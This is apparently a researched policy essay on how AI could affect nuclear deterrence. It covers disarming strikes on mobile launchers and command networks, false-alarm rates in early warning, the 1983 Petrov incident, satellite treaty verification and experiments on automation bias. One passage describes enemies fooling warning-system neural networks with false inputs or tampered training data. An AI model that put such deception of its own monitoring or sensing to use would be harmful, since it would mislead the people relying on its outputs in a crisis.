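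An attacker could instead try to block the order to retaliate, which may look easier than destroying the whole arsenal. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that accurate weapons and better sensors have made nuclear command and control especially vulnerable. AI could help an attacker find mobile command posts and software flaws. But the American network has more than 150 separate systems, and some command bunkers lie about 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

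Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten command networks, and also the hardest to assess. An attacker would probably need access to the network long beforehand, and a defender that discovered the intrusion might interpret it as the start of a disarming strike. The attacker would also have to test its malware on a copy of a secret network it only partly understood. He suggests that a cyberattack could delay retaliation, giving the attacker more time to strike the weapons themselves.

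Some countries have prepared to retaliate even if their leaders are dead. Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, and it may contain an order to retaliate. The Soviet Perimeter system had a similar purpose. Horowitz writes that, according to most accounts, it would have relayed the launch order by firing communication rockets.

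Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that a state afraid of a rival's AI might let more people order a launch, or build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals. These measures would make an attack on its nuclear command less useful, but Goldstein and Salib warn that they would also substantially raise the risk of an accidental or rogue launch.

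Governments might also want automation because it makes their threats more believable. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this in survey experiments with British members of parliament and two samples of the British public, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia. They compared nuclear threats backed by an automated launch system with threats that left the decision to people. Automation could make a threat more credible and respondents more willing to back down. Survey answers are weak evidence of what leaders would do in a real crisis, but the result suggests even a state with secure weapons might be tempted to automate.

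### Whether an AI lead could outrun countermeasures

Many of these obstacles are financial, and a country far ahead in AI might be able to afford what its rivals could not. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware tenfold. The leading country could then buy dense constellations of radar and lidar satellites, fleets of underwater drones, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

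More accurate missiles with smaller warheads might cut deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands. Missiles fired from submarines on low trajectories could travel 2,000 kilometers in about ten minutes, leaving the victim little time to launch on warning. The victim could build more silos, submarines and launchers, but each might cost more than the leading country would spend to counter it.

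This argument depends first on AI doing most of the engineering, which recent progress makes more plausible. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers expected, on average, that an algorithm would be able to do mathematical research in about 45 years, with answers ranging from about 15 years to almost 85. AI reached that point in less than ten years. Pimpale notes that by 2026, AI systems had started to make new discoveries in mathematics and physics. Horowitz concedes that if AI and related technologies advance faster than most experts assume, the risk of disarming strikes will grow.

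Cheaper engineering would not by itself make hardware ten times cheaper. Pimpale uses the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, whose spending is 28 to 48 percent research and development, 21 to 22 percent sales and administration, and 31 to 51 percent production. If AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by about 70 to 80 percent.

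Pimpale expects AI to lower the cost of production, which involves a lot of office work and expensive components. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its orientation, can cost more than $100,000, although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for research and testing. AI could do more of the research, but someone would still have to run the physical tests.

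His missile defense example relies on an even larger reduction. In it, a missile costs $1 million, and AI lowers the price of an interceptor a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold cut would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, before counting the extra interceptors needed for misses and decoys.

The leader would also have to build all this before its rival could respond. In his longer essay, Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years, and he thinks it could improve its technology faster than the defender could adapt. But he grants that defenders can build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly, and that even infinitely capable AI would have to wait for people to run experiments. Rivals could see thousands of new satellites and interceptors going into orbit, and would not need equally good AI to hang nets over roads. At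 sea, physical limits would make it hard for the proposed satellites to detect deep, slow submarines.

Some of the obstacles to destroying mobile missiles on land are less reliable. If an attacker knows where an off-road launcher is when the attack begins, firing from submarines with a ten-minute flight time reduces the number of warheads needed to cover the launcher's possible positions from 36 to 9. The submarines would have to come within range undetected, but this tactic does not depend on a breakthrough in AI.

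AI's progress in mathematics is a better guide to its progress in some parts of weapons development than in others. A computer can check a formal proof soon after AI writes it, but engineers have to charge and discharge a battery many times to learn how long it lasts. They also have to test sensors in bad weather, and factories need machines and materials. Software is the part of a disarming strike most like mathematics, and it includes the programs that find launchers in satellite data. AI could improve this software quickly, and Winter-Levy points out that rivals might not notice, because the satellites would stay the same.

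A sudden advance in analysis could therefore make launchers vulnerable without their owner knowing. A government that waits for proof of the danger may respond too late, which is a good reason to patrol unpredictably and use decoys now. Other precautions are riskier. Driving launchers faster, for example, makes accidents more likely.

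## Whether AI could improve warning, awareness and treaty verification

AI could help the side that fears an attack. Early warning systems can miss real attacks as well as raise false alarms. Better software might reduce both errors and detect a real launch sooner, giving leaders more time to think. It could also show a government that its rival is not preparing to strike, and help each side check that the other is keeping to a treaty.

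### The 1983 false alarm

In 1983 the Soviet Union's Oko warning satellites reported five American missile launches. Horowitz and colleagues write that Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, faced a siren, a red screen flashing "launch" and "missile strike", and a system that gave the warning its highest level of confidence. Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 but reported a malfunction. He was suspicious because the satellites reported so few missiles and the warning radars had not picked them up, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024).

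Depp and Scharre take the case as a warning about automation, since software often lacks Petrov's sense of context. But a better system could have used both of his clues. Austin Long, a nuclear policy scholar at MIT, argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that AI could combine satellite and radar data with records of past launches and intelligence about an adversary's readiness. The American warning system is already highly automated, and Long thinks the risk of a false alarm from AI is probably modest compared with the risk from the existing system, though he gives no figures for either.

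The wording of an alert also matters. The satellites had detected a flash, but the screen reported a missile strike. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a system reporting only a flash would encourage less automation bias, although the officer would then need time to interpret it. Similarly, Depp and Scharre would prefer an algorithm to report that a missile is "fueling" rather than "preparing to launch".

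### How far to believe an alarm

Suppose one in 100,000 of the events a warning system judges is a real attack, and the system detects 99 percent of attacks but raises a false alarm for one in 1,000 harmless events. Over 10 million events, it would detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so the chance that any alarm is real would be about 1 percent. If AI cut the false-alarm rate to one in 10,000, the system would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and the chance that any alarm is real would rise to about 9 percent.

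An officer who believed every alarm from the improved system would still be wrong ten times out of eleven. The improvement eliminates 9,000 false alarms that could have led to a terrible mistake, but it does not justify acting on the alarms that remain. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in 10 million for an alarm to be 99 percent likely to be real.

These numbers are illustrative, and real attacks are surely much rarer in peacetime, though more likely in a crisis. If one event in 1,000 were an attack, the same tenfold cut in false alarms would raise the chance that an alarm is real from about 50 percent, Petrov's estimate, to about 91 percent. Petrov might have found it much harder to dismiss an alarm from a system with that record. Better software therefore makes false alarms rarer but more convincing. Cutting them tenfold makes a mistaken launch less likely only if leaders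 become less than ten times as likely to act on each one.

Adding a second sensor can improve warning more than a better algorithm can. The United States looks for confirmation from two independent sources, such as satellites and ground radars. If each had the original error rates and their errors were unrelated, both would mistake the same harmless event for an attack only once in a million such events. In the peacetime example, a double alarm would have about a 91 percent chance of being real, although requiring both alarms would catch 98 percent of attacks instead of 99. AI could weaken this safeguard if the same program interpreted data from both sensors, because one flaw could then cause both errors. Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should require two separate algorithms, each trained on different data.

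### Missed attacks, missing data and deception

A government can also use better software to make its warning system more sensitive. Horowitz and colleagues, drawing on Lora Saalman's 2018 research, report that American officials worry most about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more about failing to detect a sudden strike on China's nuclear forces in time.

China might therefore use AI to catch 99.9 percent of attacks while leaving the false-alarm rate at one in 1,000. It would miss a tenth as many attacks as a system that catches 99 percent, but an alarm would still have only about a 1 percent chance of being real. A secure second-strike capability would reduce the pressure to catch more attacks rather than reduce false alarms. China has greatly enlarged its arsenal since Saalman's research, which may have eased the fear.

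It is also hard to know how accurate a warning system is. Nobody has data from a large nuclear attack, so developers have to train and test their software on simulated ones. This is less of a problem for detecting a launch than for predicting one, because satellites have observed many missile tests. Horowitz and colleagues point out that there are no data on what reliably precedes a surprise nuclear attack. A country preparing to strike first may look just like one that expects an attack and is preparing to retaliate. Machine learning could detect unusual activity but not the reason for it.

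An enemy could also deceive the software. Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that false inputs could make neural networks give wrong answers with high confidence, and that someone could tamper with their training data. An enemy planning a disarming strike would want the system to miss the attack, while a third party hoping to start a war would want a false alarm. A system that performs well on ordinary events could still be vulnerable to either kind of deception.

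### Whether faster warning gives leaders more time

Horowitz argues that recognizing a launch sooner could "buy back time" for leaders to deliberate, making a hasty response to a false warning less likely. But AI cannot lengthen a missile's flight time, so it can save at most the minutes that people and machines now spend analyzing the data. Leaders benefit only if they use those minutes to think or to check the warning.

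AI that speeds up warning might not give leaders more time to deliberate. At the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable in February 2026, one panelist argued that slowness can itself calm a crisis because it leaves room for diplomacy. Shanahan quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, telling the Senate in 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". Faster detection gives a president more time, but a military that also speeds up decisions could end up with no more time for doubt than before.

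### Watching the other side

A Soviet computer program called VRYAN, from the Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack", is a discouraging precedent for Horowitz and colleagues' hope that AI could reassure leaders by showing them what a rival is doing. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, built it to compare American and Soviet strength and to tell leaders when they would need to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to supply information that matched what the leadership already believed, and the program's results then strengthened those beliefs. Many of the leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them more inclined to trust its numbers. In 1983 Moscow reportedly put some forces on higher alert during a NATO exercise, Able Archer, because it feared the exercise was cover for a real attack.

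More data would not necessarily have helped, because the bias was in the choice of data and in the question the program was built to answer. Satellite images are harder to slant than agents' reports, but analysts still have to interpret them. A government that expects an attack can read an empty missile garrison as preparation for a first strike, even if its rival sent the launchers out only to protect them.

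### Counting weapons without inspectors

Counting a country's weapons to verify a treaty is easier than judging what its leaders intend. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Russia had already suspended its participation and opposed intrusive inspections. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposed keeping the treaty's limits, resuming data exchanges and using satellites in place of inspectors.

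Each side would help the other's satellites see its weapons. For example, it could open silo doors as a satellite passed over, or paint a unique code on every mobile launcher and bomber. AI would help find, classify and count bombers in optical and radar images. To let satellites count warheads, crews could uncover the top of a missile at an agreed time. The images would not show whether an object was a nuclear warhead or a decoy, but they would set an upper limit on the number of nuclear warheads the missile carried.

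The SALT II treaty of 1979 is a precedent for verifying arms limits without inspections. The US Senate never ratified it, but the United States and the Soviet Union observed it until 1986, relying on satellites and other intelligence. Satellites have improved greatly since then. Korda (2026) recounts in *Eyes in the Sky* that in 2021 independent researchers discovered 320 new missile silos in China, which China had not agreed to show to anyone.

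AI helps mainly by handling the volume of images. Long notes that the US agency that analyzes satellite imagery already uses machine learning for much of its initial processing, because there are too many images for people to examine. The Federation of American Scientists lists some forms of verification support among the lower-risk uses of AI. Analysts can recheck a surprising count the following week, while a president has only minutes to assess a missile warning.

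This slower pace also helps answer the objection that information good enough to reassure a rival is also good enough to target weapons. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, each with its own code, and each is away from its garrison on a random half of all days. A satellite photographs every garrison once a week. After ten weeks, there would be about a 91 percent chance that it had photographed all 100 launchers. But on the day of an attack, about 50 would be away from their garrisons, and the pictures would not show where. An hour-old image is good enough for verifying a treaty but of little use for targeting a moving launcher.

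Treaty verification is not completely separate from targeting. Codes on launchers that are visible from space would help an attacker follow individual launchers and ignore decoys. SALT II also barred concealment that would impede verification, but nets and decoys are among the best protections for mobile missiles. A new agreement could require openness only at garrisons and let crews hide their launchers in the field. That would give little reassurance in a crisis, when the launchers had left and a rival most wanted to know what they were doing. AI can help verify a treaty without revealing where every launcher is, but it is much harder to see how it could provide continuous reassurance without doing so.

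The main obstacle to using AI for treaty verification is political. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the Trump administration has failed to engage constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons since New START expired. New START also prohibited interference with the satellites used to verify it, and the Aerospace Corporation's *Noninterference with National Technical Means* points out that this formal protection ends with the treaty. Better image analysis by AI is of limited use if the other side is free to blind the satellites.

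### Trusting machines too much or too little

Warning systems still depend on the people who use them. In 2003 the crews of American Patriot air defense systems had the final say over whether to fire, but they trusted their system's incorrect identifications and shot down two friendly aircraft. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite error, rejecting their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shooting it down, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

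*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both tendencies with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden airplane belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received advice that they believed came from an AI or a human analyst. The advice could be right or wrong, and participants could change their answer after receiving it.

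People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time when the advice came from an AI. The figure rose to 25 percent among people who knew somewhat more and fell to 16 percent among those who knew the most. This suggests that a little knowledge of AI makes people rely on it more, while a lot makes them more careful. Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always an error.

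In the 2026 study, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjusting for other differences. Kahn and colleagues think military and AI training may explain the gap, but they did not test this.

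They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This would suggest that distrust is the bigger problem, but the figure is doubtful because they counted any failure to change an answer as a rejection. The number of trials is about what one would expect if they had included every easy round with AI advice, so many of the "rejections" may be cases in which the participant already agreed with the AI.

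Cadets identifying airplanes for a small amount of course credit are also in a very different situation from officers facing a possible nuclear attack. The experiment could not test whether people overlook a danger when the system gives no alert, which is how automation bias would contribute to a missed attack. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently very accurate, as a good warning system would be.

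### Why militaries might be careful

Horowitz replies that many predictions of disaster assume governments will act against their own interests. Militaries want systems that work, and they test them strictly. Difficulty validating AI already hinders its adoption by the US military. Leaders also want to control the use of nuclear weapons themselves, so they have little reason to hand the decision to a machine. Horowitz therefore thinks a state is unlikely to adopt AI recklessly if it is confident in its second-strike capability.

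He describes three stages in how people come to trust a new technology. In the first, people are more excited about the technology than its performance warrants, and automation bias is the main danger. Failures and disappointment then produce a trust gap, in which people distrust a machine because they underestimate how well it performs. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones. In the last stage, calibration, experience makes people's expectations realistic.

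In nuclear warning, officers in the first stage, early excitement, could believe a false alarm, while officers in the second, the trust gap, could ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm. Horowitz adds that a small trust gap might help guard against automation bias in missile warning. He presents the stages as a conceptual model and acknowledges that some technologies skip the early excitement. His experiment with Kahn supports the idea that knowledge improves judgment, but it compared different people at one time, so it cannot show that militaries will pass through the stages in this order.

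Calibration is also harder for nuclear warning than for most technologies. Harmless events happen every day, so officers can learn how often a system raises false alarms, but they cannot learn from experience how often it misses attacks. If developers keep replacing the software, even what officers have learned about false alarms may soon be out of date.

Horowitz expects the desire for control to restrain most governments from automating nuclear decisions, but it could push some toward automation. He notes that authoritarian leaders often distrust their own soldiers and might see algorithms as a way to keep those decisions in fewer hands.

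### Poseidon and the promises of human control

Horowitz calls Russia "admittedly a large caveat" to his argument. An uncrewed, nuclear-armed torpedo like Poseidon seems to be the kind of weapon a cautious military would avoid, although he notes that people dispute whether it exists and how close it is to deployment. The danger would depend on how it was used. Depp and Scharre point out that ballistic missiles are also uncrewed, and that launching one is a human decision to attack. Sending a nuclear-armed drone on patrol is different because it puts the weapon beyond direct human control before anyone has decided to use it.

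By most outside assessments, Russia's second-strike capability is secure because it already has many ways to retaliate. Horowitz suggests that Russia is interested in weapons like Poseidon because it sees itself as weaker than the United States in conventional forces and so relies more on nuclear ones. That is plausible, but it makes his prediction harder to test. If the prediction depends on how secure a government feels, almost any risky weapon can be taken as evidence that its owner felt insecure. Poseidon shows that a country with a large arsenal may still pursue risky weapons, though it does not refute the argument.

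Official policy gives the argument some support. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain made a similar promise about political control, and both countries joined France in a similar statement. China endorsed human control over nuclear use in the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi. Horowitz's list of governments that have made such commitments does not include Russia. Russia also kept its Perimeter system after the Cold War and said in 2018 that the system had been improved.

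These promises barely cover the information behind a decision, as Shanahan warned. He also notes that the 2022 joint statement does not mention AI, and that a passage on nuclear weapons was removed from an international declaration on military AI before publication. Shanahan saw no evidence of plans to put AI directly into nuclear command systems. A year later, Kimball wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to do this so they could process information faster, although he did not name any systems. He added that governments had not agreed on how to define human control or how to hold one another to it.

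A president could keep all these promises and still order a launch because of an alarm that nobody had questioned. Depp and Scharre ask whether it would be enough for an officer to pass on an algorithm's recommendation, or whether someone must first examine the data and reach an independent judgment. Petrov was able to judge for himself because he knew the radars had detected no missiles.
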